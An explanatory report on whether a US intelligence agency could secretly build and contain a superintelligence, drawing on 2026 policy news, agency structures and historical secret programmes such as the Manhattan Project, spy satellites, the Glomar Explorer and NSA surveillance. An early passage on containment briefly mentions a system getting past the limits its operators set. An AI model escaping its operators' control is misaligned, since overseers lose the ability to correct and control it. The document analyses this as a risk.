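# Could an intelligence agency secretly build and contain a superintelligence?

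## What a secret superintelligence project would be, and which agencies could run one

A superintelligence is an AI system that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual task, from mathematics and engineering to strategy and persuasion. A secret superintelligence project would be an attempt to build one, with a government hiding the project's existence, purpose or results from the public. People usually suspect American intelligence agencies, which have long done classified technical work and have budgets that outsiders cannot itemise. In a 2011 debate, people were already asking about two of them, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA). IARPA is fairly clearly a poor candidate because of how it spends its money.

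Concealment means keeping a project hidden from the public, the legislature or foreign states. Containment means keeping the AI system and its model weights under the control of the organisation that holds them. The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone who copies them has the model. Containment can fail because a person carries the weights out, or because the system gets past the limits its operators set. The project can stay secret after either failure, since a foreign service that steals the weights, for example, has good reason not to reveal the theft. A company may also guard its model well despite wide press coverage. An agency's good record of keeping secrets is therefore weak evidence that it could contain a superintelligence.

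### The word and the government's label

Since September 2026, "Super Intelligence" in a US federal document can mean any artificial intelligence. On 22 September, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that "artificial" makes the technology "sound fake", according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*. A week later he signed the order that the White House published as *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026). Section 2 requires federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI" in letters, websites, reports and policy papers, according to the full text in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*.

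Section 3 gives the new words the same meaning that "artificial intelligence" already has in US law. That definition covers any machine-based system, such as a spam filter, that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards goals that humans have set. Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'* prints the legal definition alongside the one AI researchers usually use, in which superintelligence is a still theoretical stage where machines surpass humans in every domain. The two definitions have almost nothing in common. Croxton (2026) writes in *'Super Intelligence'* that Trump had rebranded AI "with an existing term of art".

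MeriTalk reports that the White House has already used the new term, "Super Intelligence", for America.gov, a portal where people ask a chatbot about government services. IARPA's *Leadership* page lists "applied SI" among the agency's priorities, between advanced sensing and microelectronics. An official who announces a "Super Intelligence" programme may therefore mean a tool for sorting documents. An agency with a superhuman system could also truthfully call it "Super Intelligence", and readers could not tell which was meant.

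*What's In A Name?* (2026), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, notes that the order, number 14434, changes no statute and puts no duty on private parties. Laws and older documents keep the old term, so anyone searching the record needs to use both. The meaning may also change, because the president's science adviser had 60 days, until late November 2026, to propose a legal definition reflecting the capabilities praised in the order's opening. Arnold & Porter adds that only Congress can change the statute and that the order does not specify whether the proposal will become public. For now, "Super Intelligence" with capitals is the federal label for AI in general, while "superintelligence" in lower case means the superhuman kind.

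### The agencies

The NSA, which belongs to the Defense Department, intercepts foreign communications, breaks other states' codes and protects the US government's own. It has always needed big computers and mathematicians to use them. Of the bodies discussed here, it comes closest to already having the right staff in secure buildings. It also has a growing official link to the AI companies. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) describes a bill under which the NSA's Artificial Intelligence Security Center would run a three-year pilot, sharing intelligence about threats with developers of frontier models (the most capable AI models at a given date). The centre would also offer outside researchers a test-bed for AI security work, including tests of models before deployment. This work is defensive, but it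 would put NSA staff in regular contact with the people who build the strongest systems.

The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) recruits human sources, hacks computer systems, carries out covert operations and writes analysis for the president. Its director, John Ratcliffe, has elevated its Center for Cyber Intelligence to a mission centre in charge of offensive cyber operations, according to FedScoop's *CIA restructures tech, acquisition offices for the age of AI*. The CIA looks to outside companies for technology. Ratcliffe said a new purchasing scheme is meant to complete most commercial deals within six months, and credited it with nearly 400 acquisitions so far.

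The National Reconnaissance Office (NRO) buys and operates spy satellites. It is relevant here mainly for its experience in having contractors build very large, expensive machines in secret, rather than for any knowledge of AI. The US government did not admit that the NRO existed until 1992, about three decades after founding it.

The Director of National Intelligence (DNI) sits above these agencies, coordinates them and puts together their common budget, but has no large collection or computing operation of their own. The office has been shrinking. *Pulte announces 30% ODNI staff reduction hours before Clayton vote* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that Bill Pulte, then its acting head, announced a 30% staff cut in July 2026 without disclosing how many people the latest round affected. His successor, Jay Clayton, has since gained influence over AI policy (DiMolfetta, 2026, *US spy chief tapped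 as White House AI czar*). Clayton also leads the new Super Intelligence Force at the White House, whose members include the vice president and the treasury secretary (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*), but this is a policy job and doesn't give him a laboratory.

IARPA, part of the DNI's office, funds research and does not build large systems. According to IARPA's *About Us*, it has no operational mission and deploys nothing directly to the field, though other agencies can take up the results if they want them. A briefing from IARPA (2017) describes how its programmes work. Teams in universities and companies compete for contracts, grants and prizes. Each programme runs for three to five years, independent testers check the work, and the teams publish peer-reviewed results and data as far as possible. Most of the research is unclassified. The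 programme managers all hold term-limited appointments, according to IARPA's *Our People*, so the agency regularly replaces the people a long secret project would need to keep.

The sums are also small. Jason Matheny, IARPA's director from 2015 to 2018, told Trajectory Magazine for its article *Quantum Leaps* that testing and evaluation took about $2.5 million a year in a typical unclassified programme, roughly a quarter of the budget. The whole programme therefore got about $10 million a year, which is decent funding for a handful of university teams.

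None of this has changed in the direction that the suspicion would require. IARPA launched five AI programmes in April 2026, and Smith (2026), in *IARPA Unveils Five AI-Focused Research Programs to Advance Intelligence Capabilities*, goes through them:

- ARCADE is an assistant for designing electrical circuits.
- COSMIC combines commercial satellite data with public location data and has an AI agent answer analysts' questions about them.
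- DECIPHER works out slang and coded language.
- LocUS finds where someone filmed a video from its sound and pictures.
- MOVES assesses neurological conditions from video.

All five are tools for particular jobs, and none would involve training a giant general model. In July IARPA (2026) opened a "Solutions Marketplace" through which firms and individual developers offer products to the agencies. When announcing the programmes, IARPA said its director, Russell Miller, wants it to be the agencies' ["front door"](#) for emerging technology. The Senate bill would have IARPA study how the agencies' use of AI might contribute to accidental escalation and what happens when hostile AI systems meet the agencies' own, and report to Congress on each.

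The public record cannot rule out a classified IARPA programme to build a superintelligence, because it would not show one. But IARPA's structure makes one less likely. It is a funding office with rotating managers, and it would have to become a different kind of organisation first. IARPA could plausibly fund an important idea, but someone else would have to use it to build the system.

### Grades of secrecy

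The United States protects secrets in layers, each restricting access to fewer people. The broadest is classification. Officials mark information Confidential, Secret or Top Secret according to whether its release could cause damage, serious damage or exceptionally grave damage to national security. To read it, a person must have a clearance at that level and a need to know the information for their work. A great many people hold Top Secret clearances, so the marking alone protects a large project rather poorly.

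Agencies also divide information about intelligence sources and methods into compartments, often under codewords, and each compartment has its own list of people whom officials have admitted ("read in"). A mathematician with a Top Secret clearance may know nothing about the compartment that colleagues across the corridor work in. Compartments suit a big project because a worker can do one part, such as cooling a machine hall, without learning what the machines compute.

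A special access programme limits who may know of it more tightly than its classification level alone requires. Only a few senior officials, among them the Secretary of Defense and the Director of National Intelligence, may create one. The government admits that an acknowledged programme exists, and usually gives its broad purpose, but keeps the details secret. If a programme is unacknowledged, even its existence is secret, and the people who work on it may not confirm it. US law still requires officials to inform certain members of Congress about unacknowledged programmes.

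A cover story gives onlookers a false or partial explanation of what they can see, such as a new building, a power line or the sudden hiring of computer scientists. Clearances and lists can't hide these things, because they only keep people away from documents. A partial explanation would be easy to give for an AI project, because the agencies now buy AI openly and in quantity, so they have an innocent reason to bring in chips, contractors and specialists.

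### What a project can hide, and from whom

A secret project has three things to hide: its existence, its purpose and its level of capability. Its existence is the hardest to hide when the project is large. Its purpose is easier, because outsiders may know of a data centre and believe that it stores intercepted messages. Its level of capability is easier still, at least for a while, since it may show only in test results that a few dozen people have read. An agency could admit to training AI models, say truthfully that they help its analysts, and hide only that the latest one outperforms every expert it employs. For a superintelligence, the level of capability is the most important secret, and the loose federal label makes it slightly easier to keep.

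Audiences also differ in how much they know about the intelligence budget. The public sees only a total for the National Intelligence Program, which was a request of $81.9 billion for fiscal 2027, according to the Senate Intelligence Committee. The details are in a classified annex. Spending whose purposes are secret, even where the total is public, is called a black budget. The annex goes to the president and to the appropriations committees of both houses, and any senator may read it under the committee's rules. Congress therefore includes some members who know a lot about this spending and others who have never asked about it.

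No American rule limits what rival states look at. They have spies, and they also have their own satellites, interception and other sensors, which arms-control negotiators call "national technical means".

Whether a project is secret depends on whom it is hidden from and which facts are hidden. In a hypothetical case, the NSA builds a windowless complex in the desert and tells the local paper that it is a records archive. The public believes this, but the congressional intelligence committees have read in a classified annex that the complex is for training a very large AI model. The secrecy was chiefly meant for China, whose analysts correctly guess the purpose when they see in satellite pictures that the cooling equipment is far too big for an archive. They still don't know how capable the model is.

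### Three routes to the system

The obvious route is for an agency to build the system alone. It would buy the chips, find the electricity, hire the researchers and train a model from scratch. No AI company would need to know, but the agency would have to assemble everything a frontier laboratory needs and either hide it or explain it away. The NSA is the least implausible agency to attempt this.

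An agency could instead take over a company's effort or work inside it, by legal compulsion, by contract or by placing its own people there. The data centres and hiring would then have a public explanation, so the agency would have to conceal only the project's purpose and capability. But many of the company's employees would not have agreed to secret work, and they may notice that the best model has disappeared from the product plans. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) reports that in June 2026 Trump ordered a voluntary scheme for officials to scrutinise frontier models before release. This gives the government some early access to the models, but far less than control over them.

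The easiest way to keep the project secret is to adapt a company's model. An agency obtains a copy of the weights, puts it on a closed network and trains it further on classified material. This takes far less hardware than starting from nothing. The company knows that it supplied a model but need not learn what the agency did with it. But the result depends heavily on how capable the company's model already is. If it is well short of superintelligence, the agency has to make the remaining progress itself, and the more progress it has to make, the more the project resembles building a superintelligence alone.

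The agencies' public activity looks much more like that of customers than of rival laboratories. *How Intelligence Agencies Are Changing to Embrace AI* (Collins, 2026) describes the CIA, the NSA and the Defense Intelligence Agency reorganising to adopt AI quickly. ExecutiveGov reports that a House bill for fiscal 2027 would significantly increase funding for access to frontier models for intelligence collection and cyber operations. Paying for access is ordinary procurement and no sign of a hidden project, but it does mean that an agency starting one would probably build on a company's work.

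The evidence has to cover four questions, and answering yes to one doesn't settle the others. Could an agency build a superintelligence itself? Could it obtain one from a company? Could it hide the project from the public, from Congress or from rival states? Could it keep the system and its weights under control?

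## What past secret US programmes show about hiding large projects

The US government has already hidden projects that cost billions of dollars and employed thousands of people, and they are the best evidence on whether an agency could hide an AI project. The projects had little in common, so it helps to ask the same questions about each: how many people worked on it, what it cost, how long it was kept from the public, whether Congress and the rival state knew, and how it was revealed. Often a project was well hidden by one of these measures and poorly hidden by another. Most Americans first heard of the atomic bomb after Hiroshima, but Stalin had known about the project for years.

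### The Manhattan Project

The US Army took over work on the atomic bomb in 1942, and the Air Forces dropped the first one on Japan in August 1945. In *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?*, the historian Wellerstein (2013) cites a once-secret personnel report showing that 125,310 people were working on the project at its peak in June 1944. Because turnover was high, he estimates that about half a million people worked on it during the war, or one American in 250. The project cost about $2 billion. Vannevar Bush, who ran the government's wartime research, had guessed $400 million when he asked President Roosevelt to approve it.

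Hardly any of these people knew what they were making. Wellerstein guesses in *Restricted Data*, his history of nuclear secrecy, that maybe 1% of the staff knew before Hiroshima that the goal was an atomic weapon, according to Shapin's review of the book, *Loose Talk* (2021). This was possible because most of the work was construction and plant operation. The factories at Oak Ridge in Tennessee and Hanford in Washington state took about 80% of the money and the laboratory at Los Alamos only 4%, according to *We Don't Need Another Manhattan Project* (Wellerstein, 2013). Building crews at Hanford lost about a fifth of their workers every month, but workers such as carpenters knew very little that they could reveal after they quit.

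The scientists were harder to keep in compartments. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, wanted everyone to know only what their own job required. Robert Oppenheimer, the director at Los Alamos, told him that progress depended on scientists talking freely across specialities, and secured regular meetings where division leaders shared problems and results. An AI project would probably face the same argument in a worse form, because anyone who tests a trained model can see what it does, whereas a machine operator at Oak Ridge could not tell from the dials that the work was for a bomb.

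Groves put the secret sites in remote places. According to Wellerstein's *Documents from Restricted Data*, the army chose an isolated mesa for the Los Alamos laboratory because officials thought secrets would leak too easily from universities. The isolation kept outsiders away from the work, but people nearby still noticed the site. Thousands of them had helped to build it, its staff shopped in Santa Fe, and the head of the site's former school told the army that everyone in town knew some scientific project was there.

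The government therefore needed newspapers to cooperate. In June 1943 the Office of Censorship sent a confidential request to 2,000 daily papers, 11,000 weeklies and every radio station, asking them not to mention atomic energy, cyclotrons, uranium and a list of other elements, according to the New York Review of Science Fiction (2017). Compliance was voluntary, with no fines, and the request also revealed to every newsroom that received it which subjects the government was worried about.

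The Manhattan Project's secrecy mostly held. The worst failure came in March 1944, when John Raper of the *Cleveland Press* returned from a holiday in New Mexico and wrote about a "forbidden city". *The worst of the Manhattan Project leaks* (Wellerstein, 2013) reprints the article. Raper named Los Alamos and Oppenheimer, guessed the population, described how workers passed half-finished parts to one another, and mentioned reports of huge explosions. He also repeated a rumour about a beam that stopped aircraft engines. Censors prevented *Time* from following up. Groves, who directed the project, considered having Raper drafted and sent to the Pacific, but dropped the idea when he learned that Raper was in his sixties.

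The Manhattan Project also had many smaller security lapses. Security staff handled more than 1,500 cases of project information reaching unauthorised people and about 100 of suspected espionage, according to the official history quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”*. Most of the leaks were careless talk. In 1943, several Protestant ministers in the South preached about the energy in uranium-235, and investigators traced the sermons to a harmless pamphlet from a Bible college in Chicago.

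Congress funded the atomic bomb almost without knowing it. Roosevelt first used discretionary funds, because Vannevar Bush had warned him that defending a request before an appropriations committee would ruin the secrecy. By 1944 those funds were no longer enough, so officials met a few leaders of each chamber and asked them to hide the money and discourage questions about it. One senator got his invitation by telephone an hour beforehand, with instructions not to tell his staff where he was going. Congress then approved $800 million under the heading "expediting production", as the reporter Catie Edmondson explains in Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project*. She found no debate about the clause in either chamber.

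Groves counted seven members of Congress whom officials had formally told about the Manhattan Project. A few others grew suspicious. The Secretary of War persuaded Senator Truman, who was investigating waste, to leave the project alone. Representative Albert Engel threatened to raise it on the House floor. The Under Secretary of War met Engel and two colleagues and recorded the conversation in a memorandum (Patterson, 1945). He told them that this was the army's most secret and most important project and that he didn't know its nature himself. He also thought Engel had been indiscreet in dictating a letter about it to a stenographer.

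Soviet intelligence learned of British and American discussions of an atomic bomb in September 1941, almost a year before the US Army set up the Manhattan Project, according to the US Energy Department's history *Espionage and the Manhattan Project* (OSTI, 1995). American physicists had also begun to withhold papers on uranium in 1940, and in April 1942 a young Soviet physicist, Georgii Flerov, noticed that Western work on fission had stopped appearing and wrote to Stalin about it. A government that hired many well-known AI researchers and stopped them publishing would risk revealing a secret project in the same way.

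Later, the physicists Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall and the machinist David Greenglass all spied for the Soviets at Los Alamos at the same time, and none of them knew that the others were spying. OSTI estimates that espionage brought the Soviet bomb forward by at least 12 to 18 months. The FBI and army investigators caught people at other sites, including the chemist Clarence Hiskey, whom Klehr and Haynes describe as a Soviet source in *The Untold Story of the First U.S.-Based Nuclear Spy*. But Wellerstein (2015) points out in *Why spy?* that the security staff at Los Alamos caught no spies, although they listened to phone calls and read the mail.

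The people in charge didn't know how badly they had failed. The project's internal history, written in 1944, claimed that quick action had prevented any substantial loss of information (Aftergood, 2014, *“Ingenuity” Could Not Prevent Atom Bomb Espionage*). Truman learned about the bomb only when he became president in April 1945. That July, he told Stalin that the United States had a powerful new weapon, and Stalin seemed oddly unimpressed.

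### Spy satellites and the NRO

A spy satellite is a better comparison than the atomic bomb for a tool that an agency wants to use quietly, because a satellite can stay secret through years of use and the bomb could not. CORONA, the first American photographic satellite programme, made 145 launches between 1959 and 1972 and returned its film in capsules that aircraft caught in mid-air. The Air Force announced the early launches as a scientific series called Discoverer. CORONA collected more than 800,000 images, which President Clinton declassified in 1995, according to the NRO.

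The intelligence historian Richelson notes that anyone who followed open congressional hearings in the late 1950s and 1960 could tell that the United States was developing a reconnaissance satellite. In September 1961 the government created the National Reconnaissance Office (NRO) and made the whole effort covert. It admitted to photographing other countries from space in October 1978 and to the existence of the NRO in September 1992.

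The secret was less tightly kept than those dates suggest. The *New York Times* mentioned the office in 1971, so briefly that nobody followed it up. Two years later a congressional report named it by mistake, and the *Washington Post* ran a long article. For some years afterwards the Pentagon's press staff confirmed the office's existence to reporters who asked, then stopped, according to the National Security Archive, a research group that collects declassified documents. The NRO's director had suggested declassifying the office in the early 1970s, but Richard Helms, then head of the CIA, feared that one harmless admission would lead to damaging ones, the Archive adds. The Department of Defense finally acknowledged the office in a one-page *Memorandum for Correspondents* (1992).

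Moscow always knew that American satellites took pictures, and it had photographic satellites of its own from 1962. In the arms treaties of 1972, each side promised not to interfere with the other's "national technical means", which included satellites. President Carter admitted to Americans that their satellites took pictures only six years later.

A few committees in Congress approved the NRO's money, but they didn't always follow where it went. In 1994, senators complained they had not understood that the office was spending more than $300 million on a headquarters near Dulles airport. The building had gone up in plain view beside a busy road, under the name of the contractor Rockwell.

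### Secret aircraft

The CIA's U-2 spy plane was an early test of peacetime secrecy. Selected members of Congress received briefings, while the public was told that the plane was for weather research (CIA, 1992). Soviet radar picked up the first flights in July 1956, and Moscow protested within days, though it mistook the plane for a twin-engined bomber. The American public learned what the U-2 was really for in May 1960, after the Soviets shot one down.

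Its successor, the A-12, was designed to spy on the Soviet Union and flew at more than three times the speed of sound. Lockheed built 15 of them, and the first took off in April 1962 from Area 51, a base on a dry lake bed in Nevada, according to the CIA's *About the A-12 Oxcart*. The airframe needed more titanium than American suppliers could provide. The Soviet Union had a lot of it, so the CIA set up front companies that posed as third-world firms to buy it. Ground crews at Area 51 also moved the aircraft under cover when Soviet satellites were due to pass.

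Too many people would eventually see or hear the CIA's A-12, so officials looked for a partial truth to tell. Some in the Defense Department wanted to reveal the YF-12A, a fighter version, because they thought a purely tactical aircraft would give away nothing about spying. CIA officials and presidential advisers objected that any version would expose the design, and they won for a while, according to a copy of the official account at The Black Vault. President Johnson announced the fighter version in February 1964. The Air Force's similar SR-71 then became famous while the A-12 stayed secret. *The Oxcart Story*, an in-house CIA article written after the A-12 retired, still said only that the secrecy had "lifted a bit". North Vietnamese crews had fired missiles at A-12s in 1967, so in one sense they knew more about the plane than nearly all Americans did.

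The Air Force's later F-117 was the first combat aircraft designed around stealth, which means returning very little radar signal. Lockheed got the contract in 1978, the plane first flew in 1981, and the Pentagon acknowledged it in November 1988, releasing one grainy photograph. The programme cost more than $6 billion, and a few members of Congress knew about it while it was secret. Crews worked at Tonopah, another remote Nevada airfield, and flew only at night. They kept ordinary A-7 attack jets there as a cover for the squadron's presence.

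The aviation press was full of rumours about a stealth fighter, especially after one crashed in a California forest in 1986 and armed guards closed off the site. That year a toy company sold a popular model of the secret plane, which it called the F-19. Enthusiasts were right that the plane existed, but the model had smooth curves and the real aircraft was made of flat panels.

### The Glomar Explorer

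In 1968 a Soviet missile submarine sank in the North Pacific, in water about 5 km deep. The US Navy found the wreck and the CIA decided to lift it, using a ship as big as a battleship with a giant claw inside. The ship was too big to hide, so the CIA gave it a cover story. The billionaire Howard Hughes agreed to pretend that he owned the ship, the *Glomar Explorer*, and would use it to mine metal nodules from the seabed. The story fitted his reputation, and other companies took it seriously enough to consider seabed mining themselves.

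The ship reached the site in the summer of 1974 with a crew of about 170. Soviet vessels watched it from close range for days and then left, apparently satisfied. The claw broke during the lift, and most of the submarine fell back. The CIA had told only a few senior members of Congress about the project. Estimates of its total cost range from about $350 million to $800 million.

The cover failed because burglars broke into a Hughes office in Los Angeles in June 1974, and the police investigation led reporters to the story. The *Los Angeles Times* printed an inaccurate version in February 1975. William Colby, the CIA director, then persuaded one editor after another to hold the story, until the columnist Jack Anderson broadcast it in March. The agency gave up its plan for a second attempt. When a journalist asked for records of the efforts to suppress the story, the CIA would "neither confirm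 nor deny" that any existed, and lawyers still call that reply a Glomar response.

### MKULTRA and the surveillance programmes

MKULTRA was a CIA programme on controlling human behaviour with drugs, hypnosis and other methods. Officers and researchers gave people LSD without their consent and in some cases without their knowledge. The programme began in 1953 and, despite its notoriety, was small, costing perhaps $10 million. It was spread across 149 subprojects at some 80 institutions, including universities, hospitals and prisons. The CIA often paid through front foundations, so many of the roughly 185 outside researchers did not know it was funding them.

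Congress did not know either. The CIA's inspector general came across the programme in 1963 and objected to the testing of unwitting people, but he reported to the director, and the secret stayed inside the agency. In 1973 Helms had the files destroyed. The programme became public in 1975, 22 years after it began, through a presidential commission and the Church Committee, the Senate's investigation of the intelligence agencies. Most of the surviving detail comes from financial records that the CIA overlooked when it destroyed the files and found in 1977 in response to a Freedom of Information Act request.

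In October 2001, President Bush authorised Stellar Wind, an NSA programme of surveillance without court warrants. The NSA collected the content of some calls and emails between the United States and other countries, and records of a vast number of domestic ones. According to a draft report by the NSA's inspector general, roughly 3,000 people had clearance for the programme by early 2007, and spending came to about $146 million. The White House briefed a handful of congressional leaders. One of them, Senator Jay Rockefeller, wrote to the vice president in 2003 that he could not evaluate the programme because he was not allowed to discuss it with staff or lawyers.

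A Justice Department lawyer who thought the programme was illegal called the *New York Times*. The paper held its story for about a year at the government's request and published it in December 2005. Bush confirmed the part the *Times* had described, the interception of international communications. *USA Today* reported the bulk collection of Americans' phone records in 2006, but the government did not officially admit to it until 2013. An exposure may therefore reveal only part of a programme and leave the public thinking it has seen all of it.

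The admission in 2013 came because Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor in Hawaii and former systems administrator, leaked the agency's files to journalists. Officials later estimated that he had copied about 1.5 million files, though how many he passed on is disputed. On 5 June the *Guardian* printed a secret court order for the phone records of Verizon customers. The next day the *Guardian* and the *Washington Post* revealed PRISM, under which the NSA had since 2007 obtained the messages of foreign targets from companies such as Microsoft, Google and Facebook. According to the leaked slides, PRISM cost $20 million a year. The intelligence committees knew about the programme, and Congress had passed the law behind it in public, but almost no one outside knew how the agency used that law.

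Compartments worked fairly well when secrets were on paper in separate safes and a clerk could steal only a folder at a time. Snowden took material on hundreds of programmes, many of which he had never worked on, because the NSA kept the documents on shared networks and trusted administrators to run them.

### The cases side by side

| Programme | People | Cost | Hidden from the public | Congress | Rival state | How it came out |
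|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | 125,310 at peak, about 500,000 in all | $2 billion | 3 years | About seven members | Soviet Union knew early, Germany and Japan heard rumours | Government announcement after use |
| CORONA and the NRO | Uncertain | Uncertain, billions over the NRO's life | 17 years for the satellites, 31 for the office, with press reports from 1971 | A few committees | Knew of the satellites from the start | Press, a slip by Congress, then official admission |
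| A-12 | Uncertain | Uncertain | About 5 years for the design, much longer for the CIA's version | A few members | Partly | Announcement of a sister aircraft |
| F-117 | Uncertain | Over $6 billion | 10 years, with many rumours | A few members | Uncertain | Official admission |
| Glomar Explorer | Crew of about 170, others ashore | $350–800 million | About 5 years | A few members | Watched the ship, missed its purpose | Burglary, then the press |
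| MKULTRA | About 185 outside researchers, plus CIA staff | Perhaps $10 million | 22 years | No | Uncertain | Official inquiries |
| Stellar Wind | About 3,000 with clearance | About $146 million | 4 years, longer for parts of it | A few leaders | Uncertain | An insider and the press |
| PRISM | Uncertain | $20 million a year | 6 years | Intelligence committees | Uncertain | Snowden |

Staff size is a poor guide to how long a project stayed secret. The Manhattan Project had many times the staff of Stellar Wind and stayed hidden for nearly as long, though it ended with a public explosion and might well have leaked in a fourth or fifth year. The number of people who understand the purpose and object to it probably matters more. OSTI notes that most of the atomic spies were volunteers who acted from belief and not for money. The lawyer who exposed Stellar Wind and the contractor who exposed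 PRISM also acted from conviction. A project to build a superintelligence would employ people from a field that argues constantly about whether anyone should build one, which seems to me a bigger problem than the headcount.

### Hiding that a thing exists and hiding what it can do

In most of these cases, outsiders learned that something was there long before they learned the details. New Mexicans knew about Los Alamos but nothing about plutonium. Soviet sailors could read the name on the *Glomar Explorer*. Aviation writers knew there was a stealth fighter.

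A newer satellite, the KH-11, shows how valuable a project's details can be even when its existence is known. Soviet forces could track the satellite by radar, but apparently did not realise at first that it took photographs, which it sent down by radio instead of in film capsules. In 1978 William Kampiles, a former CIA clerk, sold them the manual for $3,000, and after that they knew what to hide from the satellite and when.

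The atomic bomb is an exception, because its existence was a more important secret than its design. Once a city had been destroyed, physicists everywhere knew that a bomb was possible. The US government acknowledged this within days by publishing the Smyth Report, which described the science and the project in general terms but left out the engineering. A superintelligence might be similar. A rival that learned somebody had succeeded would know that the goal was reachable and worth almost any effort, even if it had no idea of the method. Until then, the agency would have the easier task of hiding only how good its best system is.

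### Why the known cases can't give a success rate

Averaging the years in the table would give a wrong estimate of how long a secret usually lasts, because the table includes only programmes that someone has exposed or the government has declassified, not those that are still secret.

Known cases make concealment from the public look harder than it is, because they leave out the programmes that are still secret. Suppose agencies began ten secret programmes in 1990, and reporters exposed five within a decade but never found the other five. Half of the programmes have then stayed secret for more than 35 years, but an outsider would know only about the exposed five and might conclude that such secrets always come out within ten years. Formulas that estimate how fast conspiracies leak have the same weakness when they are fitted to exposed cases.

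For concealment from rival states, the bias mostly runs the other way. A good spy leaves no public trace, so histories can describe a programme as well protected when it was not. American magazines were praising the bomb as the war's best-kept secret in late 1945, while Fuchs was still passing information to Moscow. The public learned only in 2019 of a fourth Soviet spy at Los Alamos, the army technician Oscar Seborer (Gibson 2025, *Betrayal, treason, lies, and spies*). Several other sources in the project are still known only by Soviet codenames. The programmes marked "uncertain" in the table may also have had spies who were never publicly identified.

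Officials also choose what to declassify, and they have been fairly generous with aircraft and satellites that worked. *Archangel* (Robarge, 2012), for example, is an official history of the A-12 by the CIA's chief historian. But the CIA burned the MKULTRA files. Official histories are therefore good evidence of what competent people managed to do in secret, but not of how often secret programmes went wrong.

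The secret programmes that remain unknown are probably not a random sample. A programme with a few dozen mathematicians can stay completely secret, as British work on public-key cryptography did for more than two decades, whereas one with factories and tens of thousands of workers leaves buildings, power lines and former employees. The bias is likely to be largest for small projects and modest for industrial ones, so it is not a reason to suspect that many projects on the scale of the Manhattan Project are still hidden.

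### Was the bomb a wartime exception?

The Manhattan Project arguably tells us little about what a government could hide in peacetime. The press accepted censorship, and one reporter dropped a story when the Speaker of the House appealed to his patriotism. The official history says that people protected information mainly out of patriotism and loyalty to the soldiers. Most participants also expected the secrecy to end with the war, according to Wellerstein, and it is easier to keep quiet for three years than for a career. German and Japanese intelligence had almost nobody in the United States and missed clues published in a Cleveland newspaper. Wellerstein thinks that only a threat on the scale of a feared Nazi bomb could justify another such project.

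The peacetime cases count against the strong version of this argument. The NRO spent billions, and the government refused to acknowledge it for three decades, even during Vietnam and Watergate, when the press had largely stopped trusting officials. The F-117 stayed secret for ten years. Some editors also continued to cooperate with the government after 1945. They held back the Glomar story in 1975 and the Stellar Wind story in 2004, though this delayed publication by only weeks in the first case and about a year in the second. Later programmes also adopted Groves's use of compartments, black budgets and minimal notice to Congress.

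But the peacetime programmes were also easier to hide in some ways. None is known to have employed close to 125,000 people. Most had a visible activity that could serve as a cover story, such as rocket launches, test flights or mining, and the outlines of several were widely known for years before anyone in government admitted to them. This record suggests that an agency could hide the purpose and performance of a multi-billion-dollar project in peacetime for perhaps five to ten years, and its existence for much less time. The only comparable success on record against a capable foreign service is the few weeks in which the *Glomar Explorer* deceived the crews of the ships watching it.

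Congress might be the easiest audience to hide a large project from. People on Capitol Hill told Edmondson that nothing like the $800 million clause could happen now, because a member would go to the press. She was less sure, because leaders would tell only a few senior members, and in her experience those who reach the intelligence and armed services committees tend to keep things to themselves. She reads spending bills for a living, and she said the phrase "expediting production" would not have caught her attention.

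## Cryptography: where secret agencies led open research

Most of the programmes above hid machines or operations. An agency with a secret lead in AI would also be hiding ideas, and the closest precedent is cryptography, the mathematics of making and breaking codes. The NSA had the field largely to itself in the United States until the 1970s, according to the National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996). Governments and former insiders have since disclosed several secret discoveries and their dates, so the insiders' lead can be measured as the time until an outsider found the same thing. The secret usually lasted much longer than the lead, because the public learned only years later that insiders had made the discovery first.

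### Public-key cryptography

Two people who wanted to exchange coded messages used to have to agree on a secret key beforehand. By the 1960s, armies were struggling to distribute all the keys they used. Ellis, who worked at GCHQ, the British counterpart of the NSA, recalls in *The history of Non-Secret Encryption* that everybody, including him, thought a shared key was unavoidable. He changed his mind after reading a 1944 Bell Telephone report about a phone line on which the recipient added noise and then subtracted it. An eavesdropper heard only the noise, even though the two speakers had never shared a secret.

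In January 1970 Ellis proved that written messages could in principle work in a similar way. The receiver would give out one key, which anybody could use to lock a message, and keep a different key that unlocked it. His proof relied on impossibly large lookup tables, so nobody could use the method in practice.

Clifford Cocks found a usable method of public-key encryption in 1973, within six weeks of joining GCHQ. He worked out most of it in his head at home in one evening, according to Chalkdust's *In conversation with Clifford Cocks*. His method relies on the fact that two large primes are easy to multiply but very hard to recover from their product. The receiver publishes the product, N, and keeps the primes secret. The sender raises the message to the power N, divides by N and sends the remainder.

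With the primes 3 and 5, for example, N is 15. The message 2 becomes 8, because 2 to the power 15 is 32,768, which leaves a remainder of 8 when divided by 15. The receiver, who knows the primes, cubes the 8 to get 512, which leaves 2 when divided by 5. The 8 itself leaves 2 when divided by 3. The only number below 15 that leaves 2 in both cases is 2, the original message. Anyone can split 15 into primes, but they can't do this for a number with hundreds of digits. *A Note on 'Non-Secret Encryption'* (Cocks, 1973) explains the method in about a page.

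His colleague Malcolm Williamson found a way for two people to agree on a secret key while communicating in public. They start from a number that everyone knows. Each raises it to a secret power, divides by a large prime, and sends the other the remainder. Each then raises the number they received to their own secret power and again takes the remainder. Both end up with the same number, which an eavesdropper cannot easily compute. Williamson wrote this down in August 1976, in *Thoughts on Cheaper Non-Secret Encryption*, but Ellis says Williamson had thought of it much earlier.

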